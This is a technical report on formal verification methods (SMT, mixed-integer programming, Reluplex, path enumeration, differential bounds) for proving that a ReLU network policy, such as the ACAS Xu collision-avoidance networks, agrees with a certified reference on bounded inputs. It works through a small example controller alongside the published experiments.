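# Proving that a neural network policy agrees with a certified reference on bounded inputs

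## What is to be proved: a policy, a reference and a range of inputs

A policy is a function that maps the state of a system, or an observation of that state, to an action. In an aircraft, the state might be the distance and bearing of another aircraft, and the action a left turn. Engineers can write a policy as a lookup table, a linear formula, or an optimisation problem that a computer solves at every step. They can also train a neural network to compute it. Often the network replaces a simpler controller that engineers have already checked by other means, and they train it to reproduce that controller's output. The simpler controller is called the reference. Whether the network agrees with the reference on every input in a given range is a mathematical question, and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, has methods for answering it.

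The swap is usually made to save memory and time. A table grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten values for each of seven variables make ten million entries. A network stores only its weights. It needs the same number of multiplications and additions for every input, whereas an optimisation routine may need many more steps for some inputs than for others.

### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on this question uses ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random, and computed a score in advance for each advisory in each state. The state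 consists of seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory.

The resulting grid has 120 million points and the table 600 million numbers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table took up over 2 GB even after its designers had thinned out the grid and made the table 180 times smaller. Older certified avionics could hold less than 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Their first network took up 2.4 MB and chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the grid points, but it ran 50 times slower than the table lookup. The system may have to evaluate the network hundreds of times within one second because there can be up to 30 intruders. So they split the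 job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one of these runs for each state, and the array took 0.97 times as long as the table lookup.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 networks that verification researchers have used ever since. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons in six hidden layers and five outputs, one per advisory, and together they take up less than 3 MB. More recent timings favour the networks more strongly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 123 microseconds for a table lookup on a desktop computer and 1.6 microseconds for a network.

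A network that departs from its reference is not always worse. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final array of Julian and colleagues had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, though it reversed the direction of its advice more often. They attribute the reduction to the network's smoother behaviour between grid points. Agreement with the reference still matters because the reference is what engineers have checked.

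### Kinds of agreement

Write f for the network, u for the reference and X for the input region, the bounded set of inputs over which the claim must hold. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The claims of interest all have the form "for all x in X":

- ε-equivalence: for all x in X, |f(x) − u(x)| ≤ ε
- top-1 equivalence: for all x in X, argmax f(x) = argmax u(x)
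- one-sided bound: for all x in X, f(x) ≤ u(x) + ε (or, from below, f(x) ≥ u(x) − ε)

Here argmax is the position of the highest score, which is the action chosen. (Some versions of ACAS Xu treat the lowest score as best, which changes only the sign.) When f and u have several outputs, the distance between them must also be defined. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, allow the sum of the differences, the Euclidean distance or the largest single difference. They also set a rule for ties, which would otherwise make argmax ambiguous. A one-sided bound suits cases where deviating from the reference is dangerous in only one direction, such as a brake that may press harder than the reference but never more softly.

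ε-equivalence of the scores does not give top-1 equivalence for free. Suppose the best action in the reference leads the runner-up by a margin m. The network may score the best action too low by ε and the runner-up too high by ε, so the choice is safe only where m is greater than 2ε. Julian and colleagues found that in many states of the ACAS Xu table the margin is small. When they trained a network on ordinary squared error, it kept the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time; a loss function that penalised errors liable to change the order raised this to 90–94%.

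Top-1 equivalence also does not cover every use of the scores. Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible states before it picks an advisory. Take two equally likely states and two actions, A and B. The reference scores the actions (3, 0) in the first state and (0, 2) in the second, while the network scores them (1, 0) and (0, 2). A scores higher in the first state and B in the second under both functions, but the reference's averages are (1.5, 1), which selects A, and the network's are (0.5, 1), which selects B.

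A table also has jumps, while a ReLU network is continuous. If the reference jumps by J at the edge of a grid cell, any continuous function must be off by at least J/2 on one side of the edge, however well it is trained. For ACAS Xu, Julian and colleagues describe a penalty that drops the clear-of-conflict score from about zero to −15 or lower across a sharp edge, so a network trained to imitate it cannot achieve an ε below roughly 7.5. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back by formula afterwards. Top-1 equivalence has a similar difficulty, since the network would have to switch actions exactly at the cell edges. A more workable claim near an edge is that the network's action matches the table's at one of the neighbouring grid points.

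### Why the certificate stays with the reference

Boniol and colleagues call the ACAS Xu tables certified, but training a network to imitate the tables does not certify the network. A proof of equivalence could extend the tables' guarantees to the network, though only for inputs in X. If top-1 equivalence holds on X, any property of the reference that concerns only the action chosen at each input in X also holds for the network. If ε-equivalence holds, a proved limit u(x) ≤ c on the reference becomes f(x) ≤ c + ε for the network, which may or may not still be good enough.

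Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their tables at grid points. The networks matched the tables at 92–99% of points where the table gives clear of conflict, but at only 57–70% of points where it orders a turn. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, since most of the grid is clear of conflict. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that the networks learned from an early version of the table, so part of the mismatch is probably unrelated to compression.

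A proof about the networks does not automatically hold for the tables either. Boniol and colleagues report that several properties that Katz and colleagues had proved on some of the networks fail on the tables. The comparison is loose because some of the original proofs covered a single network, while the later check covered whole tables. It is still enough to show that applying a proof about one to the other requires an argument connecting the two.

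Testing finitely many inputs cannot prove that the network agrees with the reference across the whole range. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues object that no such exercise can rule out a fault in a continuous network. For any finite set of test inputs, if a and b are neighbouring inputs with midpoint m, one can add to the network the term k·[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b)], where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This term is zero except between a and b, where it forms a spike whose height is proportional to k. Three extra neurons can therefore change the network's output by an arbitrary amount without changing any test result.

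One could instead test each of the finitely many grid points. That is enough if the onboard software rounds each measured state to a grid point before it evaluates the network. Otherwise, some measured states fall between grid points, where the table returns the scores of the nearest point and the network computes scores from its weights. Drawing any conclusion about those states requires knowing something about how the network's output varies between grid points.

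### ReLU networks and the programs that reason about them

Each neuron in a ReLU network adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values to get z, then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole network is one linear formula, valid on the set of inputs that produce that pattern. The network is therefore piecewise linear. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) defines such networks as those whose input set splits into regions on each of which the function is linear. Networks built on smooth curves such as the sigmoid or tanh do not meet this definition. The difficulty is the number of possible patterns, which is 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) for an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, although most of them never occur for any input.

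SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. For example, "(p or q) and (not p or q)" is satisfiable because it is true whenever q is true, while "p and not p" is unsatisfiable. A SAT solver is a program that solves this problem. For a ReLU network, the natural choice is one variable per neuron, set to true when the neuron is active.

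True/false variables alone cannot describe the network, however, because whether a neuron is active depends on arithmetic. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) extends SAT to formulas that contain statements from a theory, here linear inequalities over real numbers. A neuron with output h can then be written as "(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)". A typical SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which picks one side of each "or", with an arithmetic procedure that checks whether the chosen inequalities have a common solution. To prove agreement, one gives the solver the opposite claim. Eleftheriadis and colleagues encode both functions and ask for an input in the region at which they disagree; if none exists, the two are equivalent. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is an SMT solver with the ReLU built in.

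A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Without soundness, a result of "proved" does not guarantee that the property holds. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

A verifier is complete if it settles every instance given enough time, though that time can be very long. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves the same for top-1 equivalence. Proving that no violation exists is therefore coNP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

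A counterexample is an input in the region at which the claimed property fails. It is easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network and the reference on that one input and see whether they differ. It also gives the engineer a place to start looking for the cause.

### A small example

A pair of functions small enough to work through by hand will serve for comparing the methods. The reference pushes a one-dimensional state x back towards zero, with the action limited to between −1 and 1:

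u(x) = clip(−x, −1, 1), for x in X = [−2, 2]

The clip function replaces values below −1 by −1 and values above 1 by 1. The reference is itself a ReLU network with two neurons, because on the whole interval

u(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose training has produced a network of the same form whose weights are slightly off:

f(x) = 1 − 0.9·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.8·ReLU(x − 1)

| x | u(x) | f(x) | f(x) − u(x) |
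|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The table shows that the maximum difference between the two functions on [−2, 2] is at least 0.15, but it gives no upper limit. It also suggests a one-sided bound, f(x) ≥ u(x), without proving it. Measuring a graph could settle both questions for a function with one input and two bends, but not for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. Researchers have taken five approaches to this harder case.

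Some researchers train the network first, then give it and the reference to a solver, which returns a proof of agreement or a counterexample. Others bound the difference f − u directly, layer by layer, as in *NEURODIFF*, which checks how closely a compressed network matches the original. Control engineers can design the reference with enough margin that any network within a stated ε of it is acceptable. Others prove that the closed loop, meaning the network together with the system it steers, stays safe, instead of proving agreement. The most cautious approach keeps part of the reference on board as a Safety Net, a stored table that takes over on inputs where the network is wrong or has not been proved to agree with the reference.

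Across these approaches, researchers disagree about how large a network and how wide an input region a proof can cover, and whether a proof over real numbers still holds for a network that runs in rounded computer arithmetic. They also disagree about how far to trust a verifier's answer, since the verifier is itself a program that may contain bugs.

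## The view that a solver can prove agreement after training

On this view, a proof of agreement needs no special training. Engineers choose a network that fits the hardware, train it until it imitates the reference well on test data, and then give the network and the reference to a solver. If the solver shows that the two agree on every input in the bounded region, the proof holds regardless of how the network was trained.

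Eleftheriadis and colleagues see two advantages in this approach. An SMT solver can in principle be sound and complete for the problem, and the same procedure works for classifiers and controllers, whether or not the two networks have the same shape. In *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020) also suggest that if a small network provably agrees with a large one on the region of interest, engineers can verify other properties on the small network, where solvers are faster, and apply the results to the large one.

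### One formula for both functions

The solver receives a single formula in four parts:

1. limits on the inputs, aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for each variable xⱼ
2. constraints that make y the network's output at x
3. constraints that make r the reference's output at x
4. the opposite of the claim, written in terms of y and r

Parts 2 and 3 share the same input x. If each function had its own input variables, the solver could compare the network at one input with the reference at another, and it would nearly always find a difference.

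Part 4 depends on the kind of agreement. For ε-equivalence measured by the largest single difference, it is "yᵢ − rᵢ > ε or rᵢ − yᵢ > ε, for some output i". If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, one inequality covers all outputs, but each absolute value has two cases. The Euclidean distance contains squares, which linear arithmetic cannot express. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define the Euclidean version, but their program does not support it.

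Top-1 equivalence turns into one query per pair of actions. For actions i and j, with i ≠ j, the solver looks for an input at which the reference scores i highest and the network scores j highest:

rᵢ ≥ rₖ for all k, and yⱼ ≥ yₖ for all k

ACAS Xu has five advisories, so there are 20 ordered pairs and one query for each. Top-1 equivalence holds only if none of the 20 queries has a solution. Running the queries separately also identifies any advisories the network sometimes confuses, which is useful because confusing a weak left turn with a strong left turn is less worrying than confusing left with right.

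To handle ties, Eleftheriadis and colleagues replace some ≥ signs with > so that the lower-numbered action is chosen. Mixed-integer programs do not allow strict inequalities, so Kleine Büning and colleagues require the reference's best score to exceed every other score by a small fixed margin. The query excludes inputs where the reference's two best scores differ by less than that margin, so the proof does not cover them.

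### Encoding the network

Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs. An SMT encoding represents each neuron, with weighted sum z and output h, by the two-way case split given in the previous section. Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) credits Pulina and Tacchella (2010) with the first encoding of a network as constraints for verification. Their method handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons, according to Katz and colleagues.

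Mixed-integer programming (MIP) is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has no "or", so each neuron gets a binary variable δ, equal to 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The encoding also needs limits m ≤ z ≤ M that hold over the whole input region, with m < 0 < M. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies the method to power systems, uses this form:

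- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − m(1 − δ)
- h ≤ Mδ

If δ = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second gives h = z. If δ = 0, the fourth line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second line gives z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect, because z stays between m and M. Over the whole region, a neuron with M ≤ 0 is inactive and one with m ≥ 0 is active, so neither needs a binary variable.

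A MIP solver also maximises an objective. Kleine Büning and colleagues use the disagreement between the two networks as that objective, because a plain satisfiability query may return an input at which they differ only slightly. The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is not good enough, the solver picks a neuron, treats δ = 0 and δ = 1 as separate problems, and repeats the process on each.

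Tight limits m and M matter a great deal because, when δ can take fractional values, h can rise to the line M(z − m)/(M − m). This line passes above the bend of the ReLU, and wider limits raise it further. Kleine Büning and colleagues compute the limits by interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. They then tighten these limits by solving small mixed-integer programs that span two layers, allowing 20 seconds for each.

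### Encoding the reference

The reference needs constraints of its own, and its form decides how many extra cases they bring.

| Reference | Constraints | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear law | r = Kx + k | none |
| Linear law clipped to [−1, 1] | v = Kx + k; r = −1, v or 1 depending on v | three per output |
| Decision tree | for each leaf, the tests on the path to it and the leaf's action | one per leaf |
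| Lookup table | for each cell, the limits of its box and the stored scores | one per cell |
| Second ReLU network | the same as for the first network | two per neuron |

If the reference is a tree or a table, its output is constant within each case, so the query only has to encode the network. For a table cell whose advisory is a strong left turn, the solver searches that box for an input at which the network selects another advisory. The difficulty is the number of boxes. ACAS Xu has 120 million grid points, or about 2.7 million for each of the 45 networks. For top-1 equivalence, neighbouring cells that share an advisory can be merged into larger boxes. This does not work for ε-equivalence, because the cells' scores still differ.

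The reference can be a polynomial instead of a piecewise linear function if the solver accepts polynomials, as the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 does. To compare a small ReLU network f with the Chebyshev polynomial 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 on [−1, 1], a user gives Z3 the network's case splits, the limits on x and the inequality |f(x) − (8x⁴ − 8x² + 1)| ≥ 0.5. If Z3 shows that no solution exists, the network stays within 0.5 of the polynomial throughout the interval.

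### The example, case by case

For the clipped controller u and the slightly inaccurate network f of the previous section, subtraction gives

f(x) − u(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x + 1) − 0.2·ReLU(x − 1), for x in [−2, 2]

Two ReLUs have four patterns:

| ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 1) | Inputs | f(x) − u(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −2 ≤ x < −1 | 0 |
| active | inactive | −1 ≤ x < 1 | 0.1x + 0.1 |
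| active | active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 0.3 − 0.1x |
| inactive | active | none | – |

The fourth pattern is impossible because x would have to be both below −1 and at least 1. In each of the other three, the difference f(x) − u(x) is linear, so its extremes lie at the ends of the interval. The largest gap is 0.2, at x = 1, which was not among the six test inputs in the previous section. This maximum proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.25 but not for ε = 0.15, where every x strictly between 0.5 and 1.5 is a counterexample. The difference is also never negative, which proves that f(x) ≥ u(x), as the test results only suggested.

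The subtraction made this easy because f and u have the same two hidden neurons. If the solver receives them as separate networks, the joint query has four neurons and 16 patterns, but still only three can occur. The MIP relaxation allows f − u to reach 1.05, about five times the true maximum, because it doesn't force matching neurons in the two networks to take matching values. Branching on the first neuron of u, and then on the second neuron of f where the first is active, lowers the bound to 0.2 in all three resulting cases. If the encoding used m = −1000 and M = 1000 instead of the true limits, the bound on f − u before branching would be about 899. The solver must treat u − f in the same way.

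### How Reluplex avoids most case splits

Splitting on every neuron at the outset is infeasible for a network with 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues therefore built Reluplex on the simplex method, the standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep each variable within its limits. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may break some limits. It repeatedly picks a variable outside its limits and moves it back, adjusting others so that the equations still hold. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can change within its own limits to bring it back, the problem has no solution.

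Reluplex treats the input z and output h of each ReLU as separate variables and allows them to temporarily violate h = ReLU(z). It first corrects any variables that are outside their bounds. Then it picks a pair that violates the rule and changes z or h so that they match. This may push another variable out of bounds, which must then be corrected in turn. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after it has repaired the same pair five times.

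In the example, let z₁ = x + 1 and z₂ = x − 1, with outputs h₁ and h₂, and let the query be 0.1h₁ − 0.2h₂ ≥ 0.16. The procedure starts at x = 0 with h₁ = h₂ = 0. The left side is then 0, so the procedure raises h₁ to 1.6 to satisfy the query. Now h₁ = 1.6 does not match z₁ = 1, so it raises z₁ to 1.6, which moves x to 0.6 and z₂ to −0.4. Since h₂ = 0 is the correct output for z₂ = −0.4, all the constraints hold, and the procedure has found x = 0.6 as a counterexample to ε = 0.15 without any splits.

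Reluplex can also complete a proof without splitting, because it derives tighter limits as it runs. Suppose the query is 0.1h₁ − 0.2h₂ > 0.25. Since h₂ cannot be negative, h₁ must exceed 2.5. The first neuron is then active, so z₁ > 2.5 and x > 1.5. That makes z₂ greater than 0.5, so the second neuron is active too. With both active, the difference is 0.3 − 0.1x, which is below 0.15 when x > 1.5, so no input satisfies the query. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the derived limits often settled all the rest.

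Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each query had a solution, and each solver had four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and Z3 and CVC4 answered none. The result is weaker evidence against MIP than it appears, because they gave Gurobi a single very large constant instead of computed limits for each neuron. The example shows how much that can loosen the relaxation.

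### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties they had chosen for the ACAS Xu networks. One property requires that the network not report clear of conflict when the intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. Reluplex proved this on all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total. It spent over four and a half days on another property, a limit on the clear-of-conflict score for distant, slow intruders, which it proved on 41 networks before timing out on the other four. Of the six properties that concerned a single network, four held, one failed and Reluplex timed out on one. The deepest chain of nested splits had 69 levels, far fewer than the 300 neurons.

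None of the ten properties refers to the lookup table, so the proofs alone do not establish agreement with it. One property requires a strong right turn everywhere in a small box where the intruder is near and approaching from the left. If every table cell overlapping the box also specifies a strong right turn, the proof also establishes top-1 equivalence there. Confirming this would require checking those cells, and showing agreement over the whole operating range would require repeating the proof and the check on enough boxes to cover it.

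Reluplex ran out of time on the property with the widest input region, which suggests that this last step may be difficult. The property forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, for every angle, for distances from 0 to 60,760 feet and for speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Katz and colleagues also used two copies of one network side by side to try to prove that a small change in the input never changes the output much anywhere in the input space. They succeeded only on small networks, because two copies have twice as many ReLUs and the query covers the whole input space.

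### Equivalence experiments with MIP

Later researchers studied equivalence itself, but they compared networks with other networks, not with tables or control laws. The practical reason, according to Kleine Büning's *Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks* (2022), is that engineers compress networks to fit the control units of cars and aircraft, and few methods can verify that the compressed version still behaves like the original.

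Kleine Büning and colleagues started with a network that classified 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU neurons. They compressed it either by setting its smallest weights to zero and retraining, or by training smaller networks to imitate it. When they let the pixels take any allowed values, Gurobi found a counterexample for every pair of networks within a minute. Some of these inputs did not look like digits at all.

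They then confined the inputs to regions around five dense clusters of training images and searched for the largest radius around each cluster's centre within which top-1 equivalence still held. The searches took one to 30 minutes on a laptop processor. The radii stayed roughly the same when up to half of the weights were set to zero, but shrank at 80% and 90%. They also tried a weaker criterion, under which the original network's top class only has to be among the compressed network's top two. These searches reached a three-hour time limit and gave only upper and lower bounds on the radius.

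Restricting the inputs makes sense for digits, because nearly all 64-pixel patterns are noise that no one will feed to the network. A controller's inputs can't be restricted as freely, because they must cover the physical range in which the vehicle operates, and the action may matter most in a rare state within that range. However, training data can cover the whole range of a controller with five or six inputs, which is impossible with 64.

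### Following both networks piece by piece

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* replaces the single large query with many small linear ones. The method passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, representing the set as all points c + Gα, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and α is a vector that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Each layer's weights act directly on c and G. When a ReLU's input is positive for some points in the set and negative for others, the method splits the set in two and follows each part separately.

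After a piece passes through the reference network, the method takes the original inputs that belong to the piece and runs them through the second network, where it may cut the piece further. At the end, both networks are linear on every piece, with outputs c₁ + G₁α and c₂ + G₂α for the same α. The difference is (c₁ − c₂) + (G₁ − G₂)α, and a linear program finds its maximum. For top-1 equivalence, the method divides each piece by the reference's best action and checks that no other action can score higher in the second network. In the example, the method would cut [−2, 2] at −1 and 1 and produce the three possible rows of the case table.

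The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so instead of cutting at every ReLU, the refined version first encloses the bend of the ReLU in a parallelogram and checks whether the looser set still satisfies the claim. If it does, the method skips all further cuts on that branch. Otherwise it goes back and cuts. This reduced the total time on nine benchmark pairs from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. A simulated version that was given the stopping points in advance took 635 seconds, so better rules for choosing where to stop could still more than halve the time.

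The nine pairs included two original ACAS Xu networks, each paired with a retrained network of the same shape and with a smaller network trained to imitate the original. The table gives times in seconds for path enumeration and for the MIP program of Kleine Büning and colleagues, with a three-hour limit.

| Pair | Claim | Path enumeration | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1,1 and retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 | over 3 hours |
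| ACAS Xu 1,1 and smaller | ε = 0.05 | 85 | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1,2 and retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1,2 and smaller | ε = 0.05 | 109 | 320 |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 | 20 |
| Digits, small | top-1 | 14 | 4 |
| Digits, medium | top-1 | 95 | 4 |
| Digits, large | top-1 | 13 | 26 |
| Digits, larger | top-1 | 707 | 386 |

Path enumeration did better on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and MIP did better on most of the digit networks, which have 64. This is encouraging for control policies, which often have few inputs, and each pair with a retrained network has 600 ReLUs in total. But the times don't show how much of the operating range a proof could cover. For each pair, the experimenters chose an input region large enough to be hard for the unrefined version of their method, and the method slows down as the region grows. All four ACAS Xu results also concern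 the scores, and the table contains no top-1 proof for a collision avoidance network.

### Equivalence experiments with a general SMT solver

Eleftheriadis and colleagues wrote out the full joint formula and gave Z3 ten minutes per query. In their smallest case study, networks read ten bits and report whether the sequence contains three or more 1s in a row. Each of the eight pairs had one network with a single hidden layer and one with two. Z3 proved one pair top-1 equivalent in 182 seconds, found counterexamples for five, and ran out of time on the two largest. In the equivalent pair, one network had a hidden layer of 35 neurons and the other had two layers of 15. If the inputs really are bits, there are only 1,024 possible sequences, and running both networks on each would settle the question almost at once.

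Proofs were far harder to get from Z3 than counterexamples. On full-size digit images with 784 pixels, it returned counterexamples for nearly every query, usually within two minutes, and proved no two separately trained networks equivalent. It could prove in about 25 minutes that a network with 5.6 million parameters equals an exact copy of itself, presumably because the two halves of the formula are identical. When Eleftheriadis and colleagues altered one weight in a network with 7,960 parameters, Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the altered network's scores were close to the original's, but ran out of time on top-1 equivalence. With two altered weights, it ran out of time on every criterion.

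Their third case study is the closest to this report's question. They trained a network with six inputs to imitate a model predictive controller that keeps a car in its lane. Such a controller chooses its action at each step by solving an optimisation problem. The network outputs a steering angle between −1.04 and 1.04 radians. They compared the network only with versions of itself from different stages of training, not with the controller. The claim to be proved was loose, allowing the angles to differ by almost 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, but Z3 could neither prove nor refute it in ten minutes for any of the three pairs.

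These results come from a general-purpose solver with a direct encoding, so they provide little evidence about what a specialised solver could do. The group that developed path enumeration has since switched to another technique. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) tracks the difference between the two networks through the layers.

### When the proof fails

A failed proof can still be useful to an engineer if the solver returns a counterexample. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties required a network to report clear of conflict or to continue a weak left turn when the vertical separation was large. Reluplex found an input at which the network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. There were already signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining.

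A counterexample can also expose a fault in the reference. Kleine Büning and colleagues show several disagreements, including one digit that the compressed network misread and another that the original misread. They suggest retraining the original on the digit it misread. If the original were a certified table or control law, such an error would call for a review of the certificate.

Path enumeration had its clearest lead in finding counterexamples. With a two-minute limit per query, it found one in 890 of 900 queries, while the MIP program, which spends much of its time looking for any consistent set of binary values, found one in 305. However, the test was easy because the experimenters had built each input region around a point where random sampling had already shown the networks to differ. Evaluating both networks at the centre would have solved all 900 queries. A solver is more useful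 for finding disagreements that sampling misses, which these queries did not test.

Retraining that fixes one property can break another. Suppose it changes the weight 0.9 in f to 0.95. The largest gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so ε = 0.15 now holds. But at x = 2 the network now outputs −1.05 where the reference outputs −1, so the one-sided bound f(x) ≥ u(x), which held before, is now false. Any change to the weights invalidates the earlier proofs, so the solver has to repeat them all.

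Engineers can instead keep the network and narrow the claim to inputs where agreement holds. In the example, agreement within 0.15 fails between 0.5 and 1.5 but holds on the rest of [−2, 2], which is three quarters of the range. Kleine Büning and colleagues automate the search for such a region, using a ball around a chosen centre. Maximising the radius directly does not work, because the solver can pick the centre itself as its input and then increase the radius without limit. So they minimise the radius at which a disagreement above a small threshold appears. Smaller disagreements might still occur closer to the centre, and a separate proof at a slightly smaller radius has to exclude them.

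Running out of time is the worse outcome. An SMT solver that stops early, as Z3 did on the lane-keeping networks, gives neither a proof nor a counterexample. A MIP solver that stops early still gives an upper bound on the disagreement, which is a valid ε but may be too large to be useful. In the example, a MIP solver that stopped before it first branched would have proved only that f exceeds u by at most 1.05, which is more than half the controller's output range of 2.

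## The view that the difference should be bounded directly

The MIP bound of 1.05 in the example was loose because the solver did not force matching neurons in the network and the reference to take matching values. Interval arithmetic has a worse version of this problem. Both functions always receive the same input, but a verifier that computes bounds for each function separately and then subtracts them has to combine the network's highest output with the reference's lowest, even if the two occur at different inputs. On this view, the verifier should compute bounds on the difference f − u and carry them through the layers, which researchers call differential verification.

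In the example, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 3 on [−2, 2], and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Separate interval bounds are

- u(x) ∈ 1 − [0, 3] + [0, 1] = [−2, 2]
- f(x) ∈ 1 − 0.9·[0, 3] + 0.8·[0, 1] = [−1.7, 1.8]

Subtracting them puts f − u in [−3.7, 3.8], which is useless for a controller whose output only ranges from −1 to 1. If the verifier subtracts the weights first, the same arithmetic gives

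f(x) − u(x) ∈ 0.1·[0, 3] − 0.2·[0, 1] = [−0.2, 0.3]

The true range is [0, 0.2]. Some error remains because intervals still allow ReLU(x + 1) = 0 and ReLU(x − 1) = 1 together, although no x produces both.

In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested three verifiers on the extreme case of proving that a network agrees with an exact copy of itself. Their tool, also called ReluDiff, did so in less than a second. ReluVal, an interval-based verifier for single networks, timed out after several hours on a combined network that computed the difference. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, could not prove it however long it ran.

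### Carrying the difference through a layer

Suppose a neuron in the reference outputs a and passes it on with weight w, while the matching neuron in the network outputs b and passes it on with weight v. The two contributions to the next layer differ by

v·b − w·a = v·(b − a) + (v − w)·a

The term v·(b − a) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (v − w)·a adds the difference that this layer's weights create. Both are small if the two networks are similar. The verifier adds these terms over all incoming connections. The second term depends on a, so the verifier also computes bounds for the individual networks. In the example, the hidden layers are identical, so b − a is zero and only the difference in output weights contributes.

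The ReLU is harder. Let z be the input to the reference's neuron and z′ = z + d the input to the network's. The ReLU never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1, so the network's output minus the reference's always lies between 0 and d.

A verifier can often be more precise if it knows which state each neuron is in. Researchers call a neuron unstable if it is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. With three possible states each, two neurons have nine combinations:

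| Reference neuron | Network neuron | ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| inactive | active | z′ |
| active | inactive | −z |
| inactive | unstable | ReLU(z′) |
| unstable | inactive | −ReLU(z) |
| active | unstable | max(−z, d) |
| unstable | active | min(z′, d) |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d |

In the row where the reference neuron is active and the network neuron is unstable, the reference neuron outputs z. The outputs differ by d if the network neuron is active and by −z if it is inactive, so the difference is always the larger of d and −z. Rows in which one neuron is active and the other inactive seldom apply to similar networks, because d must then be at least as large in magnitude as the active neuron's output.

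For example, a reference neuron might compute ReLU(2x) and a network neuron ReLU(2.1x), with x between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. Subtracting their separate ranges gives [0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1]. But the difference between their pre-activations, d = 0.1x, lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

### From intervals to zonotopes

Plain intervals lose information even in linear layers. The range of 2.1x − 2x on [−1, 1] comes out as [−4.1, 4.1] if the verifier subtracts the two ranges, but as [−0.1, 0.1] if it keeps x as a symbol and simplifies the formula to 0.1x. ReluDiff keeps such formulas for as long as it can. At an unstable neuron it usually has to replace the formula with two fixed numbers.

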